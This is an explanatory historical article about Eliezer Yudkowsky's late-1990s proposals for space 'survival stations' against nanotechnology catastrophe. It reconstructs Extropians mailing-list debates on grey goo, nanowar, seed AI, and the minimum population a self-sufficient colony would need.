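# Survival stations: refuges from a technological catastrophe that comes before safe AI

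## What a survival station was meant to protect against

A survival station is a refuge, probably in space, that could keep people alive without supplies from Earth and grow into a new society. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), proposed such stations in *The Plan to Singularity*, a planning document written in 1999 and 2000. He feared that a technology able to kill everyone would arrive before a safe AI that could prevent its use. In that case, humanity would survive only if some people were living beyond the technology's reach.

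The technology was molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Yudkowsky had argued about it for years on the mailing list of the Extropians, a loose movement that grew up in California in the late 1980s around the magazine *Extropy*. Extropians wanted to use technology to end ageing, raise human intelligence and settle space, and many of them were libertarians. On their list, people who took nanotechnology and machine intelligence seriously could argue about which would come first. Yudkowsky was nineteen at the start of 1999 and had no institution behind him. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he helped to found, was not founded until July 2000. He wrote in the plan that the cause had begun online and that the most likely board members were scattered across the planet. So the early arguments survive as emails, full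 of guessed numbers and positions that changed within months.

### Machines that copy themselves

Everyone on the list took their picture of nanotechnology from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who published *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and later reissued it as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Drexler complained that existing technology handles atoms "in unruly herds". A smith or a chip factory moves trillions of them at once without controlling where any single atom ends up. He proposed a machine called an assembler, which would follow a stored program, holding a reactive molecule against a workpiece until a bond formed, then fetching the next one. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they link amino acids into a protein in the order given by a strand of RNA. Drexler expected engineers to start from machinery of that kind and work towards sturdier devices that could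 build with many more materials. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler.

If an assembler can build whatever its program describes, it can also build another assembler. That would make it a replicator, a machine that copies itself from the material around it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, reprints Drexler's earlier calculation of how fast this could go. He assumed a replicator that contains a billion atoms, a deliberately high figure, and places a million atoms per second. It would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes under good conditions. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies would also make copies, so the number of machines would double every thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be $2^{36}$, or over 68 billion.

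All 68 billion replicators would weigh little more than a milligram, assuming their atoms were carbon. They would weigh more than a tonne after 66 doublings, a little over eighteen hours from the start, and more than the Earth after 138 doublings, or about thirty-eight hours. Real replicators would run short of material and energy long before that, and how soon they would do so became a separate research question. Even destroying 99.9 per cent of the machines would undo only about ten doublings, so if growth remained unchecked, the outbreak would return to its old size in under three hours.

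### Accident and war

Grey goo is an outbreak of artificial replicators that consume living matter to copy themselves. In the usual scenario, somebody builds a replicator that can feed in the wild and accidentally loses control of it. Nanowar is the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, with or without replicators.

Yudkowsky's emphasis shifted away from grey goo. In *Re: Major Technologies*, a message of January 1999, he defended a forecast in which the most likely killers were grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. By August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (1999), he wrote that he was worried about deliberately developed weapons, not goo. In the plan, he called nanowar far more likely than grey goo and far deadlier.

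His reason was that he thought the proposed defences would lose every time to "red goo", his name for the military kind. Some nanotechnologists hoped for "active shields", defensive machines spread through the environment in advance to find and destroy rogue replicators, roughly as an immune system does. In January Billy Brown, another member of the list, pointed out that the people at the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit Drexler had co-founded, took goo seriously and had thought hard about avoiding it. Yudkowsky granted that shields might cope with malfunctioning assemblers. A weapon does seem harder to stop than a malfunction, because its designer can study the shield for gaps. But it doesn't follow that the weapon would win every time, and Yudkowsky gave no argument for that.

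In August Yudkowsky guessed how long after the arrival of nanotechnology other developments would follow: three months for military attack goo, six months for spaceships, a year for shields against grey goo and two years for a working lunar colony. He thought shields against military goo would never come. He didn't explain how he reached these figures, but his argument depends on their order, with the weapons arriving well before anyone is living on the Moon. His correspondent, who posted as den Otter, expected people to escape into space before nanotechnology destroyed the Earth. Yudkowsky didn't see where the lunar colonies would come from. If Zyvex, a Texas company that was trying to build an assembler, succeeded, he expected the US government to confiscate the technology, and then either to conquer the world or to keep the secret until it leaked and somebody launched a pre-emptive nuclear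 strike. He could see only a dictatorship or a nanowar as the outcome.

In his January message, Yudkowsky gave four reasons why deterrence wouldn't hold as it had between the nuclear powers. Nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, a country could develop them with less visible warning, they would be better suited to a first strike, and the side that used them would gain more. Deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has and expecting to survive an attack with enough left to retaliate. A hidden arsenal that can grow in weeks undermines both conditions. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to nanoweapons might also fire its missiles while they were still effective.

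The only analysis he considered even halfway sane was a paper called "Nanotechnology and International Security". A paper in the archives of the Foresight Institute, apparently the same one, makes the case in more detail. It takes two rivals of roughly equal strength whose arms factories run entirely under advanced AI. Each feels pressure to begin a full-scale build-up before the other does. Once the build-up is far along, forces in close contact at sea and in space give the advantage to whoever shoots first. The danger is greatest when the technology is new and the arsenals are secret and untested. (Space is one of the battlefields here, which is awkward for anyone who plans to hide there.)

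Yudkowsky was more certain of the outcome than of how it would come about. In an appendix to the plan, he admitted that he found it hard to visualise the descent into chaos and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take. The deterrence argument gives decent grounds for expecting a dangerous arms race, but it was his judgement that the race would leave nobody alive, and the emails and the plan contain no calculation to support it.

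### Most people dead, or everyone

The proposal depends on the difference between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. In the plan, Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. Billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". This sounds callous, but he also wrote that anti-disaster groups would do everything possible for the six billion people then alive. He drew the distinction because survivors of a partial disaster could rebuild and eventually reach the future he wanted, which would be impossible after extinction.

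People on the list used nuclear war as the test case. Brown argued that even at the height of the Cold War the arsenals had never come close to ending civilisation. In Brown's view, a war in 1999 would kill a huge number of people and set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, after which progress would resume. Yudkowsky found this somewhat reassuring, but he worried about whether humanity would have a better chance the second time, because he guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet. He also asked everyone on the list not to start a nuclear war deliberately, whatever they thought of the argument. In the plan he estimated the setback at ten or fifty years, thought Australia might survive, and expected the survivors to end up in much the same situation as before.

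A space station would add little protection against a collapse of that sort, since the survivors on Earth would vastly outnumber any crew. A station is worth its cost only against something that could hunt down or poison everyone on the planet. Yudkowsky thought nanowar could do this but nuclear war could not.

In 2001 he adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader category of "existential risk", which covers extinction and any other outcome that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. This includes a permanent world dictatorship that kills nobody. The plan's definition of failure did not include such a dictatorship, although dictatorship was one of the two endings he had foreseen in August 1999.

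### The AI that would end the danger

The word "Singularity" in the plan's title has several meanings. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he suggested that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter, find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an "intelligence explosion". In the plan, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity in two ways. The older definition is only the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. As a goal, the Singularity is the existence of at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

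Yudkowsky's route there was a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, with each improved version designing the next. The closest existing program was Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It used rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules, including the rewriting rules themselves. One rule changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". When a rewritten rule crashed, Eurisko discarded it and continued. Eurisko had no general intelligence, and its self-improvement never accelerated. Yudkowsky guessed that a better design would at some point jump from below human ability to far above it, too quickly for anyone to misuse the stages in between.

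Den Otter objected in August 1999 to the idea that a more powerful technology could make a dangerous one safe. He wrote that nanotechnology is stupid goo that one can trick or avoid, whereas a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways through any defence. Yudkowsky replied that the extra power hardly mattered, because people are equally dead whether a weapon vaporises the planet or only burns it. The difference he cared about was that an AI can have a conscience. He also conceded that any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier.

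He gave a fuller answer by 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. An AI with good goals could develop nanotechnology itself, working eagerly on defences and refusing to build weapons. A sufficiently powerful one might act as a kind of operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, preventing anyone from harming anyone else without consent. Success with AI would cut the risk from nanotechnology by more than success with nanotechnology would cut the risk from AI, so he argued that AI should come first. This argument works only if the AI's goals really are good.

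Survival stations were part of Yudkowsky's plan for what to do if nanotechnology arrived before AI. He estimated even odds of nanotechnology by about 2010, perhaps earlier, and AI around 2020 if progress continued at its then-current rate. He wanted to close that gap by speeding up AI, aiming for 2010 and preferably 2005. In an email from early 1999, reproduced in the satirical Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it".

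The same post describes the young Yudkowsky as rushing to build "friendly AI", but that label came later. The plan of 1999 and 2000 used the term "seed AI". Yudkowsky did care how such a mind would behave, and by October 2000 the Singularity Institute was promising that its design would be friendly to humanity. "Friendly AI" became the standard term with *Creating Friendly AI*, which he finished in June 2001. He defined it there as producing AI behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them.

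His views had changed along with his vocabulary. In January 1999 he had told Brown that keeping a seed AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things, and in the plan he wrote that humanity could not afford to be picky about which kind of Singularity it got. In 2001 he needed nearly a book to explain how to get an AI's goals right. He also now counted AI among the existential risks, noting that "badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth of eleven on Bostrom's list of sudden ways to go extinct. The stations in the earlier plan were a precaution only against grey goo and nanowar.

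## 1997 to early 1999: proposals to move people into space before nanotechnology spread

By August 1997 Yudkowsky was proposing to put people beyond the reach of nanotechnology, and at that stage he meant everybody. The idea came from an argument on the Extropians list about whether any defence against hostile replicators could work. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, started the argument on 20 August by asking whether anyone knew of research on active shields. The thread, soon renamed *Goo prophylaxis*, continued into September.

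Bostrom thought designers could rule out accidental mutation, so he concentrated on goo that someone, such as a religious fanatic, had deliberately built to destroy the world. Yudkowsky called this "black goo", which was much the same as the "red goo" in his later plan. In *NANO: Lessons learned*, Yudkowsky (1997) added that ordinary grey goo could not threaten a prepared opponent and that nobody would need to leave Earth because of it.

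### The island and the sea

Anders Sandberg, writing from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gave the others a design to attack. It was a body, factory or city with an inert skin of something like diamond and similar walls dividing the inside into compartments. Small devices would patrol the compartments, checking the surface markings of whatever they met and occasionally taking something apart to look inside. They would destroy or throw out any infected compartment they found. The devices would not need to copy themselves, because assemblers deep in the interior would make them.

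Yudkowsky replied with an argument he called "destruction by induction". If an attacker can always destroy one cell of the city, it can destroy the next one, and so on until the city is gone. The city survives only if nothing can destroy even one cell, or if it regrows faster than it shrinks. Equal losses still destroy the city when the goo surrounds it and has more material. Suppose the city has mass $c$, the goo has a larger mass $s$, and each exchange destroys a mass $k$ on both sides. After $c/k$ exchanges, the city is gone and the goo still has $s-c$ left.

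On 3 September he turned this into a general rule that in a battle between an island and a sea, the sea wins, whether the island is a spore of goo or a city. Bostrom added that both sides must have reached some minimum level of technology, because otherwise an advanced city could eat a primitive sea. Yudkowsky changed this to a minimum "but equal" level. With equal technology, the side with far more matter wins, so a few spores are doomed in a world full of defensive machines, and a city is doomed on a planet that replicators have already overrun.

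The goo must therefore be stopped before it builds up into a large mass. Yudkowsky wanted defensive machines everywhere on Earth, including in the air, the water and the molten core. Bostrom thought they would have to cover at least 99.99 per cent of the planet.

Yudkowsky argued that hard walls wouldn't save the city because the goo could use explosives. He imagined it setting off a nuclear weapon beside a city that had surrounded itself with soft defensive goo. The blast would mix the two kinds, and since there was more hostile goo than defensive goo, most of the city's surface would then be touching hostile goo. The defensive goo scattered into the sea would become isolated spores, and the city couldn't use the same tactic in return.

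Sandberg kept asking for numbers, and supplied some on how long replicators would need to build a nuclear bomb. A bomb takes about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. A tonne of the Earth's crust holds about 2 grams of uranium, of which 0.72 per cent is uranium-235. Sandberg concluded that the machines would have to process about 7,000 tonnes of rock, and his wild guess was that this would take a week. His own figures actually give nearly 700,000 tonnes, a hundred times as much. He seems to have multiplied by 0.72 instead of 0.72 per cent. The error helped Yudkowsky's side by making the bomb seem quicker to build. Yudkowsky speculated that nanotechnology might need only grams of material instead of kilograms, and asked how anyone could make quantitative comparisons between systems that didn't exist.

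That answer is fair, but it also applies to his own rule, which depends on each side losing about as much as the other. He admitted that this might not hold. If attacking used up more material than defending, the city could collect the wreckage and grow. Some of his other ways for the defence to win needed exotic physics, such as a substance $10^{18}$ times as dense as water. He judged that most of the strategic considerations favoured the attacker.

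### Replies from the defenders' side

Damien Sullivan, who posted as "The Low Golden Willow", asked how a sea of goo could cover a continent without anyone noticing. Bostrom suggested that someone could spray it over a forest from a small aeroplane at night. Sullivan answered that replicators able to eat wood would presumably be made of carbon, which burns. Only the replicators at the edge of the goo would reach new food, which would limit how fast it spread, and once people noticed it, someone would set it alight. He thought the explosion would scatter the surviving replicators over a wide area, and people would go out with flamethrowers and start building their houses of concrete. He expected this to be unpleasant and hard on the ecosystem, but not the end of everything.

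He also considered a worse case, in which New York is the last city on Earth and the goo is made of minerals that don't burn. The New Yorkers dig shaded concrete moats, which offer the machines almost no energy, and hose off any that crawl across. The city's researchers, who outnumber those of any single laboratory, study captured machines and perhaps build a predator for them. The attacker has given away its only advantage by releasing the goo. New York gains resources with each piece of ground it retakes, and eventually conquers the world.

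Bostrom fell back on the argument that the sea of goo would eventually reach the necessary level of technology, and the island would then lose. This baffled Sullivan, who replied that mindless goo doesn't invent anything, and that even if someone intelligent were directing it, they would have one laboratory against many cities.

Sullivan denied that the two sides would be equal, so his reply doesn't refute the rule that includes the words "but equal". If the sides are unequal, a large mass of goo may just be a large supply of raw material. But his scenario favored New York. His goo had no internal communications, so it couldn't make dynamite or nuclear bombs, and he declined to explain how the city had survived long enough to dig its moats. Yudkowsky's goo had nuclear weapons and battle tactics. Nobody could say which of these two kinds of goo was more likely.

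Two other members argued from biology. Mark Grant pointed out that every living body is already surrounded by microbes, and that evolution has produced immune systems that cope. He saw no proof that designed goo would do better against designed defences. Curt Adams argued that radiation from nuclear weapons would favour a city whose machines worked like living cells, with plenty of spare parts, over goo made of precise machinery that a few stray atoms could wreck. Yudkowsky replied that the goo could use cell-like machines too.

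### Shields, bunkers and distance

Sandberg disagreed that active shields were hopeless. Immune systems do a fairly good job against natural goo, though they use considerable energy, so he expected artificial ones to be feasible but imperfect. He joked that "even our equipment might get colds". He didn't think a defence had to cover the whole planet, and could imagine separate territories, each with its own immune system, whatever happened to the biosphere outside.

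Sandberg also described a refuge on Earth. If a badly programmed dishwashing machine escaped and began turning all organic life into copies of itself, he expected several groups to shut themselves into underground bases such as Cheyenne Mountain, the American military bunker in Colorado. Most people would die, but the survivors would have strong reason to find a weapon against the goo, or they could adapt themselves to living with it. His example was an accident, though. Black goo that hunted for survivors could also draw on the rest of the planet's resources, while a bunker is almost a pure case of an island.

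Although Sandberg had faith in shields, he called space "the only really proven form of defense against goo", a remark that Yudkowsky (1997) quoted with approval in *NANO: Space phase*. No defense had actually been proven, since there was no goo to test one against. But the reasoning does follow from the island and the sea, because goo could fire missiles at a habitat in space but couldn't surround it with a planet's worth of matter. Yudkowsky thought the habitat might even defeat the missiles and absorb their material, though he worried that attackers might still surround it or cut off its sunlight.

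Grant had already said that the simplest defence was not to be there. He saw two stable outcomes. In the first, the Borg, a single entity takes over the universe and removes any competitor, like the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs everyone it meets. In the second, the Armadillos, small and heavily armed groups live in deep space and distrust strangers. Grant preferred the Armadillos and placed Bostrom with the Borg. In *Goo prophylaxis*, Forste (1997) sided with Grant and compared leaving Earth to moving out of his mother's house.

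### The evacuation of the Earth

On 28 August, Yudkowsky (1997) proposed in *NANO: Directive of Evacuation* that nobody should declassify nanotechnology until everyone who wished to leave Earth had left. He suggested that the easiest way to do this without leaving anything behind was to cut the crust into sections of a hundred square kilometres, or the size of a city where that was larger, and lift each one into its own orbit under a roof. The sections would spin to provide gravity. The land surface alone could yield well over a million of them. Bostrom said the proposal sounded like fantasy, and asked whether Yudkowsky was the same person who had written about the Singularity.

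Less than five hours after the crust proposal, Yudkowsky posted a more detailed plan in four phases. In the first phase, somebody, "Drexler (for example)", develops nanotechnology in a hidden laboratory.

In the dictator phase that follows, Drexler acts without debate. He disables all nuclear weapons, strengthens people's bodies if there is an obvious and safe way to do it, builds himself a fortress and announces what he has.

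In the monopoly phase of Yudkowsky's scenario, people can debate, but only Drexler has the technology. He builds a colony for each city and launches it into space. He also builds a huge number of spare colonies for individuals and fringe groups, and a transit system between the colonies. The raw material comes from the sea floor, or perhaps from asteroids. Yudkowsky admitted that collecting the farmers would be harder and more arbitrary. By the end of the phase nobody lives on Earth, although a few hours earlier Yudkowsky had written only of moving those who wished to go.

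All this would have to happen as fast as possible, so he wanted nanotechnology centres to keep complete plans for colonies on hand. This was an early case of design-ahead, the nanotechnologists' term for designing something before the technology to build it exists. He compared the plans to pseudo-code, which programmers write to outline a program before choosing a computer language, and asked what it would cost to start on them at once.

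In the proposal's final step, Drexler makes nanotechnology freely available and gives up power. Goo would still break out, but there would no longer be a planet full of people for it to overrun. It would have to cross space as spores, which immune systems could deal with.

Yudkowsky wanted the colonies to orbit the Sun at least 10 million miles from any planet (about forty times the distance from Earth to the Moon) and at least 100,000 miles from each other. He wanted to avoid spreading contamination and to keep the goo from gaining an overwhelming superiority in material. At that spacing, a single ring along Earth's orbit would hold fewer than 6,000 colonies, so the rest would have needed other orbits. Yudkowsky himself planned to go off alone, far above the plane of the planets, perhaps with an asteroid for raw material.

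He listed four objections of his own. Attack might have an enormous advantage over defence in ordinary space warfare, so one colony could wipe out a thousand others in a first strike. The evacuation would need at least some dictatorial powers. Some colonies would destroy themselves through foolish experiments, and he couldn't say what share would be left. He also didn't see how Drexler could do it by himself, or how many helpers the "Nano King's Court" would need.

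Bostrom pressed the objection about warfare, asking why moving people into space would make a world with many nanotechnology powers possible. He also doubted that a colony's nanomachines could safely take apart incoming missiles, and asked what the colony would do about a nuclear warhead with detectors on the outside, set to explode as soon as nanomachines attacked it. Yudkowsky's distances were an answer to contamination and to the goo's advantage in matter, but they do little against a warhead, which doesn't depend on that advantage.

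In *Goo prophylaxis*, Carl Feynman (1997) argued that the secret head start Drexler described was also implausible, because nanotechnology would arrive in stages. An assembler must be stiff to build anything stiffer, so engineers would work up from protein-like materials through something like Kevlar, quartz and sapphire to diamond. Each step would take thousands of "genius-years", so nobody would get from the first stage to the last alone and in secret. By the time diamond weapons existed, the world would have years of experience in fighting weaker ones.

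Sandberg liked the Directive but saw that it was circular. Space colonies become cheap only with nanotechnology, so whoever had it would have to build homes for everyone else and then give the technology away, which he found "awfully altruistic". He expected the technology to spread slowly from laboratories to companies to households, and thought people could use that time to leave voluntarily. Hal Finney, another member, called the engineering problems huge and thought the plan required unusual confidence and arrogance. He expected the first laboratories to work on countermeasures instead and deploy Drexler's active shields before the worst attacks came.

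Yudkowsky made some concessions within a week. In his list of 3 September, the first group still disables nuclear weapons but keeps enough to destroy outbreaks of goo. Before announcing anything, however, it now develops crude immune systems and evacuation capsules, and it releases the technology only when every person has both. Yudkowsky also wanted defensive machines on every massive object in the Solar System except "a few nano-free fallback asteroids", but he didn't say who would live on those asteroids.

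### A laboratory in orbit

Eighteen months later, Yudkowsky (1999) asked for far less in *SPACE: O'Neill Colonies*, written on 12 March in response to news that a company hoped to start limited commercial space flights in 2000. O'Neill colonies are named after the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who wanted to move most of humanity into large habitats in space. According to a Slashdot article, O'Neill expected the colonies to be more than self-supporting, and to begin by building solar power satellites from lunar material.

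Yudkowsky wanted survival stations as insurance, in case he was right about AI but worked too slowly, while Drexler was wrong and worked too fast. He asked the list whether anyone could build colonies, in orbit or on the Moon, that would be ready between 2002 and 2013 and last at least a year without help from Earth. He also asked what they would cost.

The colonists would take an independent nanotechnology laboratory with them. If someone "cooks the Earth", the colonists would duplicate the technology and build a civilisation with it. Yudkowsky assumed that either the first assembler would not be a deep secret, or the military laboratories that had it would keep a channel open to space and altruistically transmit the secret before grey goo destroyed them.

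The post describes most of the survival station idea without using the term. It improves on the 1997 proposals because nobody has to rule the world or quickly build thousands of colonies. The work can begin with rockets, before nanotechnology exists, which avoids the circularity Sandberg had noticed. The colony also only needs to be away from Earth during a war for control of the planet, and doesn't have to win it.

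Yudkowsky was now planning for humanity to survive even if nearly everyone alive died. He wrote that a nuclear war would kill the colonies but spare Australia, and that the colonies would survive a nanowar, so together they covered "all the bases". He had also dropped the rule about distance. The Moon is about 240,000 miles from Earth, well inside the 10-million-mile limit of 1997, and he didn't explain why goo with a whole planet to consume wouldn't spread to a lunar colony.

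The plan still relied on altruism. It no longer required the inventor to give everyone a home in space, but it might require soldiers or scientists on the losing side of a nanowar to spend their last minutes sending technical documents to strangers. A year might also be too short. If each stage of nanotechnology took thousands of genius-years, as Feynman had said, a small crew would depend almost entirely on what Earth had sent them.

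Even a working assembler might not be enough for survivors in space. In 1997 Sullivan asked what the staff of a nanotechnology laboratory would do with the universe if they conquered it, since they probably wouldn't know how to design an aeroplane or treat cancer. He meant this as a reason for the first nanotechnology power not to destroy everyone else, but the staff of a laboratory orbiting a dead Earth would lack the same knowledge. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Billy Brown told the list that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists.

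## Spring 1999: how many people and how much industry a colony needs

Brown made his remark about specialists on 26 March 1999, while arguing with den Otter over whether a colony on Mars would be any use. Den Otter wanted to wait until nanotechnology began to look dangerous and then leave Earth. He thought a Mars colony could run for years even without nanotechnology. Brown asked what good that would do. The specialists he had mentioned would only keep existing industry going. To make technical progress as well, he said, the colony would need several million people, so that a few hundred thousand could spend their lives on research.

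"Um, how about survival?" den Otter replied the same day. He wanted a colony that could keep itself alive, rather than a full civilisation, until uploading, the proposed copying of a human mind into a computer, which he guessed was a couple of decades away. He argued that a handful of people make the real innovations and that machines could take over most of the other work in 20 or 30 years. Ships could deliver equipment long before the colonists arrived. If Earth survived after all, the colonists could stay in touch and copy its latest technology.

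### Brown's case and den Otter's answers

Three days later, Brown (1999), in *Space Colony Survival*, agreed that a colony would be a very good idea as insurance against grey goo and other "dumb" disasters. (A smart disaster would build spacecraft and pursue the survivors.) But he didn't think anyone could build a colony that would survive, and he gave four reasons.

People cannot survive elsewhere in the Solar System without elaborate machinery, so a colony that can't maintain its machinery soon dies. Brown also wanted the colony to be able to produce its own Singularity if Earth was lost, which would require it to carry on most of current science. He thought this would take tens of thousands of outstanding scientists or, more likely, a few hundred thousand ordinary ones. The researchers would need an economy to feed them and use their results. Brown put the minimum for such an economy at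 several hundred thousand people, and thought a versatile one would take millions of outstanding people or tens of millions of average ones.

His fourth reason was transport. He thought a massive worldwide effort in 1999 might put a few hundred people on Mars. If launch costs fell enough over the next 20 years to send a hundred times the mass, a few thousand people might live there and produce their own air, water and food. The colony would still need at least 100 times as many people and 10,000 times as much equipment.

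Brown saw three ways to close that gap: a hundredfold increase in wealth, nanotechnology, or AI able to do human jobs. The increase in wealth seemed unlikely without one of the other two, and he thought the colony would be pointless once either existed. He conceded that colonies would become feasible if moderately advanced nanotechnology arrived and AI turned out to be very hard. But someone would first have to solve the grey goo problem, which the colony was meant to insure against.

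On 31 March, den Otter answered him point by point. He expected Mars to be easier than a space station like the Russian *Mir*, because it has gravity, raw materials and ground to build bunkers in. The crew of *Mir* had kept their station running by improvising when parts broke. He argued that several hundred people with technical training could surely do the same if their lives depended on it, with greenhouses, edible insects and spare parts delivered by unmanned ships. He accepted that millions of people need millions to support them, but he didn't see why a few hundred would need that many.

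His plan allowed 10 to 15 years to build a base that could support a couple of hundred people for several decades. The crew would be top scientists with several tons of specialised equipment, powerful computers and samples of working nanotechnology. They would try to move human minds into something sturdier than a body, make the life support last indefinitely, lengthen their own lives or raise their own intelligence. If all of this proved too hard, they would try to build a seed AI "and hope for the best". If that failed too, the last survivors would load their frozen colleagues into a spaceship and aim it at the part of space most likely to contain intelligent life. He thought this last step was very unlikely to be needed.

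Brown replied within hours that the colony had to survive indefinitely, because it would be the starting point for a new civilisation. It therefore couldn't rely on a stockpile of spare parts, and had to be able to make all its equipment, the tools for making the equipment, the tools for making those tools, and so on. He thought the disagreement came from den Otter's phrase "functioning nanotech". If grey goo came before advanced AI, he argued, then AI must have been the harder problem, and people would have to do most of the thinking for the early assemblers, designing every object and working out how to put it together. An assembler might produce a new valve at the press of a button, but a new kind of robot would take a lot of work. The assembler also wouldn't find ore, dig it up, maintain the other machines or write software. Brown reduced his figure to a few tens of thousands of engineers,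 plus scientists and other workers, for a colony with early nanotechnology.

In his last reply, on 1 April, den Otter argued that if people had been driven off the Earth by goo, they must already have replicators that worked outdoors. Such machines, perhaps with the self-copying removed for safety, could mine Mars, make oxygen and put up simple buildings, while more delicate ones in sealed vessels made machine parts. Small teams could write the programs in months. For the sake of argument, he accepted a population of 100,000 to 200,000. A mostly automated Moon base would build a huge wheel-shaped station to carry them to Mars. He asked whether that could be done in about 30 years on a realistic budget.

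By then the two men were estimating the needs of different colonies. Brown's had to replace civilisation with tools not much better than those of 1999, while den Otter's had to keep a few hundred people alive for a few decades with tools that nobody had yet. Brown gave no calculation for any of his population figures, and most of them assumed that the colony had to produce a Singularity, which requires far more than survival. But den Otter's inference from goo to useful machines is weak. A bacterium can copy itself in the wild but can't make a pump valve, and a replicator designed to eat forests might be just as specialised. The colonists would also have to get hold of the technology, and its builders might keep it secret.

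### Genes, labour and skills

A colony can be too small in at least three ways. Its members may be too closely related, have too little time to do all the work, or lack some of the skills the work requires. Each problem implies a different minimum population, and people often quote one minimum as if it were enough to avoid all three.

List members only briefly discussed how many people a colony would need for a healthy gene pool. When one joked that the minimum was "about more than one person", Michael Lorrey replied that one woman and hundreds or thousands of frozen embryos would make an acceptable gene pool, though a colony would also need a good number of trained people from the start. Published estimates for starships that would travel for generations range from about 100 people to about 40,000. The low figure comes from a simulation in which the crew obeys strict rules about who may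 have children with whom. The high figure is for a healthy population with plenty of genetic variety and a margin for disasters. The question would hardly matter for den Otter's colony, since a crew of thirty-year-olds might live through several decades without having children.

For labour, the best-known figure is 110 settlers on Mars, from a model published in *Scientific Reports* in 2020. The model compares the hours of work that survival takes with the hours the settlers have. Suppose someone living alone would need $r_i$ hours a year for activity $i$, such as growing food or making glass. In a group of $n$ people, the hours each of them must put in fall to $r_i/n^{a_i}$, where $a_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well people can share the work. The group survives if

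$$\sum_i \frac{r_i}{n^{a_i}} \le C,$$

where $C$ is the number of hours a year that an average settler can work. One oxygen plant can serve everybody, so oxygen gets $a=0.7$, and a hundred settlers each do about one twenty-fifth of the work that a hermit would. A new building gets $a=0.3$, so each of them does about a quarter. The total falls as the group grows, and it drops below $C$ at 110 people.

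The figure of 110 is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on the author's own estimates of the hours each activity takes. To get the exponents, he estimated how much sharing would save in a group of 100 and drew a curve from there back to a group of one, so the result mostly reflects what he already believed about 100 people. He also assumes that the settlers can make their own solar cells and spacesuits without computers or robots, which he admits would be hard.

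The value of $C$ also seems to contain an error, which has the opposite effect. The model allows settlers 10 hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing, which leaves 14, and subtracts a quarter for children and others who can't do a full share. The available working time should therefore be $14/24 \times 0.75$, or about 44 per cent of all hours. The published figure is 31.25 per cent, which is $10/24 \times 0.75$, so the calculation seems to have used the 10 hours of rest instead of the remaining 14. Correcting this would bring the minimum below 110.

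Even if the number is right, a colony of that size would meet only one of den Otter's two requirements. He needed the same few hundred people to stay alive and to make the greatest breakthrough in history within a few decades. A colony at the minimum size has no hours to spare, and about half of its work goes to raising children, health care, cooking and other social tasks. It would make iron, glass and ceramics, and approach a modern society "step by step, after centuries of development".

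*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) gives an even smaller figure, 22 settlers. The researchers simulated colonists with four personality types week by week for 28 years, and counted a colony as stable if its population stayed above 10. Colonies that started with 10 people spent long periods below that level. The agreeable type was the only one to last through every run, and the neurotic type was the most likely to fail. But a settlement with 11 people left after 28 years would pass this test, and Brown probably would not have considered that the start of a new civilisation.

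Counting skills instead of hours gives a far higher minimum. In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain, without necessarily extending, the current level of technology. His lower bound was 100 million. His upper bound was about a billion, which roughly covers North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China, as quoted in *What Is the Minimum Size for a Planetary Settlement?* (2010). Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reproduces his reasoning that civil aviation alone might take half a million people, and that even a niche that needs only 500 experts has to train 20 new ones a year, as well as the people who teach them.

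Stross was also guessing, and a Mars colony doesn't need airliners, but his point about training matters more in a small group. If each person has one speciality, and every skill needs three people so that the colony doesn't lose it to an accident or illness, a colony of 300 can cover only 100 skills. Den Otter's answer was "all-round experts", who would each have to master several skills.

Some anthropologists think that small, isolated groups also lose skills they once had. Farrell (2010) brought their work into the discussion of Stross's question in *The Tasmania Effect*. The effect is named after the Tasmanians, who are supposed to have given up some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Most learners copy an expert slightly badly. In a large population, a few will match or surpass the expert, and the next generation can copy them, but in a small one there may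 be nobody that good, so the skill decays. Farrell, a political scientist who disclaimed any expertise, warned that the argument seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. A colony would have books and computers, which should slow the decay, though skills such as welding are hard to learn from a manual.

These numbers would all fall if industry could shrink. *Diversifying our planetary portfolio*, a 2007 essay in The Space Review, called shrinking it the hurdle to a lasting human presence in space. Companies on Earth spread production over thousands of sites and rely on parts arriving just in time, whereas a colony needs all of it in a compact package that a few people can run. The essay mentioned 3D printers that print copies of themselves and the nanofactories that nanotechnologists hoped for, but doubted that either would be part of everyday life soon.

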